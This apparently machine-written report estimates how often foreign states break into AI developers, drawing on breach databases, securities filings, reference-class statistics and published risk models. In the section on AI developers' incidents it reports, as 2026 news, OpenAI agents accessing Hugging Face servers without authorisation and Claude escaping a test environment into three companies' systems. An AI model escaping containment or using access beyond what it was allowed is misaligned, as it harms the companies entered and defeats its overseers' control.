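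In late November 2023, the SVR group known as Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account and then read senior executives' email. Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and filed a Form 8-K a week later. In March it added that the group had accessed some of its source code.

Midnight Blizzard also copied email from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and networking equipment. Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT group Midnight Blizzard hacked Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE)* quotes the company's filing, according to which HPE was notified on 12 December 2023 and the copying had started in May. Redmondmag's *Hewlett Packard Tapped for Months by Midnight Blizzard* (2024) reported that HPE thought the intrusion was connected to an earlier theft of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system.

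TeamViewer, a German maker of remote-access software, noticed an intruder using an employee's account on 26 June 2024. It announced the intrusion within two days and blamed Midnight Blizzard. The group had copied a staff directory with names, contact details and encrypted passwords.

F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that intruders had long-term access to the systems where it develops BIG-IP, its main networking product. The intruders took portions of the source code and details of undisclosed vulnerabilities. F5 waited until 15 October to tell the public because the US Department of Justice had asked it to delay, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). F5 blamed a nation-state without naming it. A summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, *F5 Security Incident BIG-IP Source Code Theft Spurs Urgent Actions*, reports an attribution to an espionage group based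 in China.

The SVR was responsible for six of the nine cases: the three from 2020, Microsoft in 2024, HPE and TeamViewer. That probably reflects the SVR's interest in companies whose products can give it access to government networks, and Western governments' willingness to name it as the attacker. The count doesn't show that Russia spies on technology companies more than China does.

### Three cases that fail the rule

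Google is the rejected case that came closest to qualifying. In a blog post of 12 January 2010, quoted in Cybereason's *Operation Aurora, Part 2*, Google announced that it had detected an attack "originating from China" in mid-December and had lost intellectual property. Google did not say that the Chinese government was responsible.

The intrusion at NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, fails more clearly. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the Chimera group had been in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020, looking for chip designs. Investigators found the intrusion by following a trail from a breach at the airline Transavia. NXP said the theft caused no material damage, and neither NXP nor any government seems to have publicly blamed a state.

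A May 2026 intrusion at Microsoft-owned GitHub, which hosts other companies' code, would join the list if GitHub or a government later attributed it to a state. Attackers used a poisoned software extension on an employee's device to copy code from about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to CSO Online's *GitHub admits major source code leak after 3,800 internal repositories breached* (2026).

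Requiring official attribution therefore removes Google and NXP, two of the cases most like the intrusions an AI developer fears. Both lost valuable intellectual property to intruders who may have wanted the property itself. Most of the nine remaining victims were more useful to the intruders as a way to reach other targets.

### What the sources contain

"Unchecked" in the table means that the case could be in the source. "None expected" means that the victim's statements gave no sign that the intruders took the kind of personal data that triggers a notice.

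| Case | VCDB | State breach archive | US securities filing | Filing blamed a state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Unchecked | None expected | Yes | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Yes | Yes |
| FireEye, 2020 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Unchecked | None expected | Unchecked | |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Yes | Yes |
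| HPE, 2024 | Unchecked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TeamViewer, 2024 | Unchecked | Unchecked | No | |
| F5, 2025 | Unchecked | None expected | Yes | Yes |

The table has no column for the health regulator's list because that list probably contains none of these cases. None of the victims is a healthcare provider or insurer, and none is known to have lost patients' records. TeamViewer is marked "No" under securities filings because its shares trade in Frankfurt and it does not report to the SEC.

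All three US-listed victims since the SEC's incident rule took effect in December 2023 filed a Form 8-K. That is encouraging, but such a small sample is also consistent with a true filing rate as low as 29%.

HPE is the only case confirmed to appear in a state archive, and it is there because the stolen mailboxes happened to contain personal data. Channel Futures' *HPE Employees' Data Stolen In Midnight Blizzard Attack*, citing notices filed in New Hampshire and Massachusetts, reports that HPE wrote to at least 16 employees whose driving licence, credit card or Social Security numbers the intruders had taken. A researcher using only those archives would probably record a tiny leak of staff data.

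The HPE notices also came late. According to Channel Insider's *2023 Attack Back in News as HPE Discloses Data Exposure Risk* (2025), HPE notified New Hampshire in January 2025, 13 months after learning of the intrusion. A dataset combining securities filings with state archives could count the HPE intrusion in both 2024 and 2025, although the theft began in 2023.

Neither the archives nor the filings have a field for motive, so none of the nine cases is coded as espionage. Companies can mention a state in the text of a filing, as five of the six did, but finding the mention requires reading the filing. The public datasets that researchers build from breach notices have similar gaps. *Merging Datasets of CyberSecurity Incidents for Fun and Insight* (Abbiati, Ranise and colleagues) lists the categories used in three of them. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has eight types of breach, including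 payment card fraud and lost portable devices, but none for espionage. The HPE case would be under "hacking or malware" if it were included.

### Checking the VCDB, the DBIR and insurers' files

The VCDB is the only unchecked source that an outsider could check, because its records are public. A search by company name could miss some of these intrusions, however, because VCDB guidelines make the victim's name optional. RSA might also be listed under EMC, its parent at the time, and the companies that SolarWinds' software exposed might appear only as secondary victims in a single record.

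A breach's age also affects its chance of being in the VCDB. At launch, the database mainly covered incidents from 2012 and 2013, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VERIS*, so someone would have had to add RSA's 2011 breach as an older case. The other eight came after the database's growth had slowed. But all nine were heavily reported, and Verizon selects some priority incidents, so they have a better chance of inclusion than an ordinary breach.

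An analyst who found a record would also need to check whether it lists a state-affiliated actor and an espionage motive, and when a coder last changed it. A record based only on the first news reports would miss a later attribution, as the WannaCry record does. RSA's executives, for example, blamed a nation-state about seven months after the theft.

The DBIR's cases are anonymous, but Verizon knows of some of the nine. The 2026 edition mentions F5 in a chronology of the year, and Verizon (2020) published an intelligence summary on SolarWinds within days of the news. But a mention in the chronology doesn't prove that the dataset has a coded record of the breach. If the intruders got into F5 before November 2024, dating the breach by when it began would put it in the period covered by an earlier edition, which Verizon had already published.

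The VCDB could supply a minimum count for the DBIR, since Verizon includes VCDB records in the larger dataset. If an analyst found four of the nine intrusions in the VCDB with enough detail to meet Verizon's rules, the DBIR should contain at least those four. A DBIR count would not give a minimum for the VCDB, because the DBIR also includes private cases.

Insurers' files are also closed, and no part of them is public. The victims' announcements don't show whether they had cyber policies or made a claim.

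### How much nine cases can show

Each source's coverage depends on how the unchecked cases would turn out, so the table gives the lowest and highest possible coverage, each with a 95% interval.

| Source | Confirmed | Unchecked | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities filings | 6 of 9 | 2 | 67% (30% to 93%) | 89% (52% to nearly 100%) |
| State breach archives | 1 of 9 | 5 | 11% (0.3% to 48%) | 67% (30% to 93%) |
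| VCDB | 0 of 9 | 9 | Unknown | Unknown |
| DBIR | 0 of 9 | 9 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Insurers' files | 0 of 9 | 9 | Unknown | Unknown |

The intervals use the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for small samples. Each interval contains the true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. If securities filings covered only 30% of such cases, six or more of nine would appear in them about 2.5% of the time, so 30% is the lower limit.

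A few more cases would barely narrow these ranges. The interval is about 12% to 74% for a result of 4 out of 10, and about 30% to 50% for 40 out of 100. A longer list from CSIS, a Washington think tank, has 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, not counting more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property theft. Many of the listed cases involve human agents or government targets, so an analyst would have to apply the audit's rule to each one.

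The intervals are also too narrow, because the method assumes nine independent cases. The SolarWinds, FireEye and 2020 Microsoft intrusions were part of one campaign, and each made the others more likely to become public. If they count as a single event, the list has only seven cases.

The way the cases became public also favours securities filings. The public first heard about HPE's intrusion through its Form 8-K, so without that filing the case might not be on the list. Removing HPE leaves five confirmed out of eight, or 63%, with an interval of 24% to 91%. F5, RSA and FireEye also told investors and the public about their intrusions at about the same time, and it is hard to know which of them would have disclosed theirs without a duty to shareholders.

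### Why coverage of all intrusions must be lower

The audit measures coverage of known cases, but a risk model needs coverage of all of them. Suppose there are *K* known intrusions and *U* that never became public, and a public source contains *c* of the known ones. It can't identify any of the others as state intrusions, because that would make them known. Its coverage of all intrusions is therefore

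*c* / (*K* + *U*)

which can't be higher than *c* / *K*. If there was one unknown intrusion for each of the nine known ones, securities filings would cover 6 of 18, or 33%. If there were nine unknown intrusions for each known one, the coverage would be under 7%. The audit provides no estimate of *U*.

A public source might still contain a state intrusion that isn't known to be one, such as a hack that a company reports as the work of unknown attackers. That entry would count toward the source's coverage of intrusions but not of espionage.

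The limit is less strict for private sources. A forensic firm could send Verizon a case that the victim never announced, so the DBIR might include some intrusions that the public doesn't know about, though not those that nobody has discovered.

The count also depends on the date of the audit. F5 knew about its intrusion 67 days before the public did, so a list drawn up in September 2025 would have had eight cases. A list drawn up in November 2020 would have included only RSA, although the SVR was already inside SolarWinds and its customers.

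Security firms also influence which cases become public. Research covered by Cybersecurity Dive found that commercial security firms look at only some threats and publish only some of what they see. Databases that focus on states are limited in the same way. EuRepoC, a European repository of politically relevant cyber incidents, includes only publicly reported ones and warns that this may leave out a great many.

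### Published comparisons

The closest published study, Hajizada and Moore's *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting*, compares securities filings with news reports from 2017 to 2022. Hackmageddon, a volunteer project that collects reports of cyberattacks, recorded 110 attacks on listed companies. The victims mentioned 46 of these in their annual reports, or 42%, with an interval of about 32% to 52%.

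That is lower than the 67% in the audit of state intrusions, for good reasons. Hajizada and Moore looked at annual reports from when the SEC only encouraged disclosure, whereas three of the six filings in the audit came after disclosure became mandatory. Their list also included ordinary attacks that a large company might reasonably have left out, while the audit's nine state intrusions were among the most famous of the past 15 years.

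Hajizada and Moore also made the reverse comparison, starting with the filings of 1,300 randomly chosen companies. Twenty companies disclosed an attack, and Hackmageddon had only five of those attacks. News coverage therefore missed three quarters of the attacks these companies had disclosed to investors, which suggests that a list compiled from well-known announcements, like the one in the audit, misses less publicized disclosures.

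In their results, 59% of ransomware attacks appeared in both sources, but 11 of the 13 intrusions that were neither ransomware nor data breaches appeared in only one. This supports the idea that less visible attacks are more likely to be missing from any single source, though 13 cases are few and this category isn't the same as espionage.

They also checked the health regulator's list and found 15 reports from listed companies. Six of those breaches were also in securities filings, while seven had been reported only to the health regulator. A company can therefore meet one reporting duty, and the breach may still be missing from the archive a researcher checks.

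Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, sent freedom-of-information requests to the UK regulators that receive reports about disruptions to essential services. The regulators had received 30 reports of cybersecurity incidents in 2024. The paper compares this with the 89 significant or highly significant incidents that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recorded in the year to August 2024.

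Ali and Hicks could not match the incidents one by one, so 30 out of 89 (34%) isn't a coverage rate. The NCSC also deals with organisations that the rules don't cover, which would make the reports look less complete than they are. One breach at a Swedish text-messaging supplier accounted for five of the 30 reports, which would make the reports look more complete.

Regulators described 16 of the 30 incidents to Ali and Hicks, and identified none as spying. The five in English healthcare were all ransomware. Espionage was the subject of 5 of the 14 advisories (36%) about real attacks that CISA and its allies published in 2024, but those agencies choose what to publish, so their figure is no better an estimate of espionage's true share than the regulators' zero. British companies had to report only incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of a service, so they didn't have to report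 a spy who only copied files. A regulator also withheld details of its water industry reports on national security grounds, so a few of the undescribed incidents could have been state intrusions.

Coverage can look much better for conspicuous events. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) tested public sources against 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure from 2010 to 2024. Major security vendors had published relevant signals for 42 of them (78%, with an interval of 64% to 88%). Their reports also produced signals for four of the study's 12 control cases. The audit of state intrusions has no control cases, so it can't show how often a source wrongly attributes an ordinary breach to a state.

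A larger audit could use the University of Maryland's public database, which had 16,382 events by early 2026. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn) describes a motive code for industrial espionage and, from 2025, a data type for intellectual property. The database too depends on news reports, and it excludes events without an observable effect on an identifiable victim. When the team added a much wider range of news sources in 2025, the United States' share of events dropped from 49% to 37%, which the team attributes mostly to better global coverage. An audit would therefore have to treat cases before and after 2025 separately.

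## Which companies are comparable to an AI developer?

Large software and cloud companies are probably the best comparison for an AI developer, mainly because more of the intrusions they detect become public. Chip makers are a useful second comparison, since foreign states want chip makers' secrets for their own industries. Neither group is a close match, but there are too few AI developers, and they have been targets for too short a time, to estimate a rate from them alone.

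### Why the choice of group is hard

Anthropic can be grouped with American companies, software companies, employers of more than 1,000 people or developers of advanced AI, and spies probably break into the companies in each group at a different rate. Statisticians call the choice of group the reference class problem. A broad group has many recorded intrusions, but most of its members hold nothing that an intelligence service wants. The companies in a narrow group are much more like the developer, but they may have had only one known intrusion, or none.

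A standard formula combines the errors from poor resemblance and from too few cases. If the class has a true yearly rate *p*, the developer has a true rate *q*, and the analyst observes *n* firm-years, the typical error in the estimate is

√((*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The table applies the formula to an invented developer with a true rate of 5% a year.

| Class | Firm-years | True rate | Error from poor resemblance | Error from few cases | Typical error |
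|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 4.9 points | 0.003 points | 4.9 points |
| Large technology companies | 500 | 3% | 2.0 points | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |
| AI developers | 30 | 5% | None | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |

The middle class of companies gives the best estimate here, even though its true rate differs from this developer's. Analysts can't run this calculation on real data because it requires *q*, the number they are trying to estimate. They have to judge in other ways how similar companies are to the developer, and the usual shortcut is to compare industries.

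### What the industry label changes

Verizon sorts victims by the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), and its tables have no row for AI. A developer that sells software would probably fall under Information, alongside newspapers, film studios and phone companies. One that mainly does research could fall under Professional services, with law firms, architects and vets. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists code 7372, the code for prepackaged software in an older American system. That suggests Information, although Verizon's contributors may classify the company differently.

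The table shows some of the industries in the 2026 DBIR. The last column is the espionage share multiplied by the industry's total number of breaches. This figure is a maximum because some breaches have no recorded motive.

| Industry | Breaches | At large organisations | Espionage share | Espionage breaches, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 597 | 7 | 71% | 424 |
| Agriculture | 219 | 0 | 29% | 64 |
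| Information | 1,099 | 59 | 16% | 176 |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 50 | 15% | 407 |
| Professional services | 2,558 | 58 | 5% | 128 |
| Finance | 1,300 | 50 | 3% | 39 |

Reclassifying an AI developer from Professional services to Information raises the espionage share of breaches in its category from 5% to 16%. The number of espionage breaches differs much less, at about 130 in Professional services and 180 in Information. The shares differ mostly because Professional services had more than twice as many breaches in total, nearly all of them for money. Someone assigning industry codes could even put Google's parent, Alphabet, under "management of companies", the category for holding companies, where Verizon recorded 101 breaches and listed only financial motives.

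Utilities have by far the highest share. They may be a poor comparison even though states care about them, because a state can have reasons to enter a power company that don't apply to an AI developer, such as preparing to cut off electricity in a war. Verizon also has no recorded size for 533 of the 597 victims, which may mean, as with espionage cases generally, that many came in bulk from lists of a campaign's victims. Verizon warns that differences between industries can reflect reporting rules, outside scrutiny and sample size.

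Verizon marks 59 of the Information breaches as being at large organisations and 202 as being at small ones. It didn't know the organisation's size for the other 838, so the true number at large organisations could be anywhere from 59 to 897.

If the 16% share held among the 59 breaches, about nine would be espionage. The 95% interval around nine out of 59 runs from roughly 7% to 27%, compared with 14% to 18% for the whole sector at best. There is also no particular reason to expect the same share among the 59, which include any breaches at large phone companies and film studios.

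### What company counts add

Calculating a rate also requires a count of companies. The US Census Bureau counts about six million American firms with employees, including roughly 80,000 in the Information sector and 800,000 in Professional services.

Verizon's breaches are worldwide, so they can't simply be divided by the number of American firms. North America had about 250 of the roughly 2,360 espionage breaches in the 2026 edition, or just over a tenth. If the same fraction held in each industry, and if all the North American victims were in the United States, Information would have had about 19 espionage breaches and Professional services about 14. That is about one breach a year for every 4,000 firms in Information and one for every 60,000 in Professional services. Classifying an AI developer in one industry rather than the other therefore changes the rate by a factor of 14, compared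 with a factor of three for the share.

Neither rate is believable for a leading AI developer. Most of the 80,000 Information firms are small, and many have no secrets a spy would want. An analyst could use the Census Bureau's counts by firm size to remove the small firms from the denominator, but would also have to remove their breaches from the numerator, and Verizon doesn't know the size of three quarters of the victims. The numerator and denominator have to cover the same country, industry, size band and year, or the result is meaningless.

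Official categories are also too coarse for the groups that most resemble an AI developer. NAICS has a separate code for semiconductor makers, but Verizon usually analyses industries at the broadest level, so it groups chip makers with all other manufacturers. Its main example from that group is a ransomware attack on the brewer Asahi. Defence contractors have no code of their own, since NAICS classes an aircraft maker as a manufacturer and an engineering consultancy as a professional service.

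Small classes are easier to count. An analyst can list the world's large chip makers by name in an afternoon, without Census Bureau data, and then search for intrusions at each.

### Comparing the candidates

The table rates five possible classes. The ratings are judgements based on the cases and reporting rules described so far, not measurements.

| Class | Value of secrets | State interest | Size and defences | What the public learns |
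|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | Low for most | Low for most | Mostly small and weakly defended | Mainly leaks of personal data |
| Large software and cloud companies | High | High, often as a route to customers | Large, well defended | A good deal, if listed in the US |
| Chip makers | Very high | High | Mostly large | Little |
| Defence contractors | Very high | Very high | From giants to machine shops | Very little |
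| AI developers | Very high | Probably very high | Few companies, some very large | Patchy |

The average across all companies is a poor comparison for an AI developer because it mostly reflects small businesses, which vastly outnumber large ones and have far fewer incidents each. It is still useful as a lower bound, since it would be very surprising if spies broke into a leading AI developer less often than into a typical firm.

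Large software and cloud companies resemble AI developers in size, staff and how they run their systems. Most of the nine victims in the audit, such as SolarWinds, were useful to spies because they offered a way into other networks, whereas an AI developer's model weights are valuable in themselves. But AI developers also hold other organizations' secrets, because governments and large companies type confidential material into their products. A state might break in to read those conversations without taking the model. Software and cloud companies are therefore a reasonable guide to how often states get into an AI developer's network, but a weaker guide to how often they take the weights.

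The spies who broke into chip makers wanted the secrets themselves. The Chimera group broke into at least seven companies in Taiwan's semiconductor industry within about two years, which is a lot for such a small industry. Stolen chip designs are harder to use than stolen model weights, because a state needs factories and years of practice to make an advanced chip, but could run a stolen model almost immediately if it already had enough computing power. This might make AI developers more attractive targets than chip makers.

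Chip makers are difficult to use as a comparison because cases of spying on them are hard to find. The public learned of the intrusion at NXP more than three years after it ended, so a count made in 2022 would have missed it.

Foreign intelligence services have targeted defence contractors the longest, but contractors report their incidents to the Pentagon. Many also keep their most sensitive work on networks disconnected from the internet, which an AI developer can't do with a model it sells online. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, cites experts who think commercial products can't currently defend internet-connected systems against nation states. If they are right, a breach rate based on contractors' isolated networks would be too low for an AI developer.

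The case for using software and cloud companies rests mostly on the last column of the table. Defence contractors may be just as similar to an AI developer, but their intrusions stay secret, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. This choice is a compromise that would change if the Pentagon published yearly totals of the incidents that contractors report.

### What has happened to AI developers

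AI developers' own record of breaches is short, and much of it has nothing to do with states. In 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the intruder had taken no customer data. Its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year later, when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

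In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's AI trade secrets while employed there and secretly working with companies in China. They later added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

AI developers can also lose secrets through their suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a chain of breaches that ended with outsiders using a restricted Anthropic model. A group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models. Another group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to break into Mercor, an AI recruitment company, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Mercor handles data from several model companies, some of which were reconsidering their contracts afterwards.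 This may be the same episode as the April 2026 access by data-labelling contractors that Anthropic described in its risk report. A count of intrusions at AI developers would leave out the Mercor breach, even though Mercor held the developers' data.

In July 2026, the intruders were AI models. Zimmermann (2026), in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*, reported that two autonomous OpenAI agents had accessed servers without authorisation at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own models and found that Claude had escaped a test environment and entered three companies' systems.

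Two further cases came from people looking for security weaknesses. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, mentions an "ethical hack" of OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. The article is mainly about Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that rewards researchers for finding security flaws at Anthropic. After failing for several days to break into Anthropic's own software, it turned to the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Its AI agents then found a way to meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages in less than 12 hours.

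Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not source code, model weights or users' conversations. The Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how much the findings matter for national security and whether Cathedral followed the programme's rules.

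The intrusion at Anthropic is useful evidence about how hard its business systems were to enter, but not about how often states try to enter them. It resembles the 2023 case at OpenAI, where the intruder also reached staff conversations but not the models. Staff discuss research ideas in these conversations, so a spy could learn a good deal from them without access to the weights.

In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. Yildirim reports that the engineer, a Saudi national, had allegedly been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that the FBI was exploring whether the aim was to offer information to the Saudi government. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

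| Incident | Who did it | Link to a state | Espionage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Unknown; OpenAI believed a private individual | None known | Unclear |
| Google's trade secrets, charged 2024 | An employee | Convicted of acting to benefit China | Yes |
| Anthropic's restricted model, 2026 | Outsiders, after breaches by hacking groups | None known | Probably not |
| Hugging Face's servers, 2026 | OpenAI's AI agents | None | No |
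| OpenAI staff accounts, 2026 | Ethical hackers | None | No |
| OpenAI's conference room, 2026 | An employee, accused | FBI investigating | Possibly |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Cathedral | None | No |

The only two cases with a known or suspected link to a state involved employees. Neither began with outside hackers breaking into a network, which is what most breach data describes. Insurers and the DBIR might record an employee who copied files, but they could easily have no record of a microphone in a meeting room.

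Foreign states may also have people on a company's payroll for other reasons. Verizon reports that researchers have seen North Korean IT workers turning to AI jobs. It estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that there are perhaps a few thousand such workers in all. Most seem to want the salary, and Verizon could not confirm suggestions that they also give state hackers access.

How often AI developers appear to be spied on depends on which companies count as AI developers. Microsoft trains its own models, and the audit found three state intrusions there between 2020 and 2024, so including it gives the group a worrying record. A narrower definition would cover only companies that do little except build models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has publicly attributed an intrusion at any of those to state hackers. Both definitions are defensible, but the narrower one probably makes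 the risk look too low, because intrusions by spies are the least likely to become public.

### Has AI become too valuable for past cases to count?

One could still object that no past class of companies is comparable, because AI models have become so valuable so quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Few spies in 2019 would have seen an AI company as a source of such technology, but The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models are the most tempting targets for espionage, partly because some of them could help a rival do AI research.

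A year with no reported spying at an AI company in 2019 is very weak evidence about the risk in 2026. An analyst can partly address this by selecting firm-years instead of firms, so that a company enters the reference class only from the year in which a foreign state plausibly wanted what it had. A chip maker's recent years might then count, while an AI developer's early years would not. This makes the class smaller.

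The chance of theft also cannot keep rising in proportion to a company's value. If a chip maker worth $25 billion had a 5% chance of a successful state theft each year, proportional scaling would give a $1 trillion developer a 200% chance, which is impossible. Once a state has made a company a top priority, a further rise in the company's value probably changes little. From then on, the spies' skill and the company's defences limit the chance of success.

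A stolen model may also save a rival less time than the developer's value suggests. In 2025, The Cipher Brief cited estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind American AI. A state has less reason to steal a model that its own companies will match within a year. This doesn't apply to unreleased models, which may be much further ahead.

Attacks are changing faster, which is a better reason to distrust old rates than the value of AI is. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours, and a state could presumably use similar tools against a chip maker or a software company. Defences are changing too, and Anthropic, which Mowshowitz says has $131 billion on hand, can afford better ones than most past victims could. The net effect is unclear, but because targets are more valuable and attackers are faster, past rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

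Past records from comparable companies are a rough guide to how often AI developers are spied on, but the alternatives are not obviously better. An expert who rejects every comparison and names a probability is still relying on remembered cases, and nobody else can check which ones.

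## Can the figures be adjusted for an AI developer's risk model?

An AI developer can use public breach figures to estimate its yearly risk of a state intrusion, but the range will be very wide. In the worked example below it is about 3% to 50%, mostly because nobody knows what fraction of intrusions become public, and better statistics don't solve that problem. Breach figures are more useful for showing how spies get in, and a developer can combine that information with tests of its own defences.

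### Where existing risk models get their frequencies

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published two papers on quantifying AI risks in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a method that multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm that a success causes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate how much AI helps the attackers.

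To measure that help, the team needed baselines for attackers without AI. The team built them from case studies and figures from the cybersecurity press, government agencies, police and security companies, and one expert reviewed each baseline. One baseline covers ransomware groups of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized companies. The table shows how the team estimated the number of these groups.

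| Step | Basis | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals who use ransomware supplied by others | Three suppliers with 150 customers each, five with 50 | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | Assumed to be about a third | 200 |
| Groups that attack companies of this size | Assumed to be 40% | 80 |
| Groups that both steal and encrypt data | 40%, from one website | 32 |
| Groups that get in through a software flaw | 29%, from a survey | About 10 |

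The team gave a 90% range of 1 to 40 groups. Other sources it cited found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, but it used 40% because that was the most directly usable figure. If it had used 90%, its estimate would have been 21 groups. Ransomware is also one of the easiest crimes to count, because gangs advertise their victims. A similar estimate for spies would be based on much less data.

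In the only espionage scenario, a top-priority unit of a leading state steals design files and source code from a large weapons and aerospace contractor, so the scenario doesn't give a rate for AI developers either.

SaferAI also ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They estimated how much AI of a given ability would change the ransomware baseline, not the baseline itself. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a base rate from experts, although the difference may be partly because a probability can't exceed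 100%.

For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. When SaferAI compared it with the human experts on ransomware, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the espionage scenario, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of 2025 would make spying less damaging. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline had.

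A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It repeatedly drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplied the values to produce a distribution of possible losses. This is a sound way to carry uncertainty through a calculation, but it can't supply a frequency that nobody has measured. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

In the method paper, SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. It falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the expert was checking probabilities and might not have noticed a wrong number of attackers.

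RAND (2024) instead interviewed 32 experts for its report on securing model weights, which introduced the five security levels. It sorted attacks into five categories, from amateur attempts to top-priority operations by the most capable states. It then listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights and rated each method's feasibility for each category from 1 to 5.

RAND's scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. They don't show how often such operations happen. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, a company that faced five attempts a year would have a 67% chance of at least one success that year, compared with 20% for a company that faced one.

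RAND warns that counting only detected operations would underestimate how often advanced attacks happen. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. This is useful evidence about how much public data misses, but "vast majority" isn't a number, and some of those attacks were presumably on governments rather than companies.

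Counting operations from the attackers' side avoids the problem of victims who never notice. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. According to Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), RAND's second-highest category of attack includes more than 100 operations a year worldwide. To turn 100 operations into a rate, an analyst would have to know how many organisations the attackers were choosing from. If there were 5,000 equally likely targets, each would face a 2% chance of an attempt per year, and if there were 500, about 20%, but a leading AI developer is surely a more likely target than average.

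Dean's forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and bases its frequencies on polls and analogy. Security professionals at AI security workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading US model before 2030. Dean also assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading US developer's secrets are compromised, roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a team of 200 would have a 63% chance of including at least one spy. But a secret wartime weapons project differs greatly from an AI company, and the Manhattan Project figure counts only the spies who were discovered.

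The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Like RAND's scores, this is evidence about whether an attack would succeed, not how often states attempt one.

### Dividing by coverage

The simplest correction is to divide the recorded rate by the source's coverage. If a source contains a quarter of all intrusions and shows a rate of 3% per firm-year, the true rate is 12%.

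This adjustment works if someone has measured the coverage, if the coverage is the same for the developer as for the other companies in the class, and if every recorded case is real. Health officials can measure coverage for an infectious disease by testing a random sample of people, including those who feel well. No public study seems to have searched the networks of a random sample of companies for spies. The audit of nine known intrusions measured coverage only of cases that became public, so it can give only an upper limit on coverage of all intrusions.

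The second condition also fails, because a large software company listed in the United States is more likely to disclose an intrusion than a private AI developer is. A developer that used the listed company's coverage to interpret the lack of recorded intrusions in its own industry would underestimate its risk.

An analyst who is unsure about the coverage can't just divide by the average coverage. Suppose the recorded rate is 3.2% and coverage is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Dividing by the average coverage of 30% gives about 11%. But the true rate would be either 32% or about 6%, which averages about 19%. This is higher than 11% because low coverage raises the estimate by much more than high coverage lowers it.

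### Reweighting by industry or contributor

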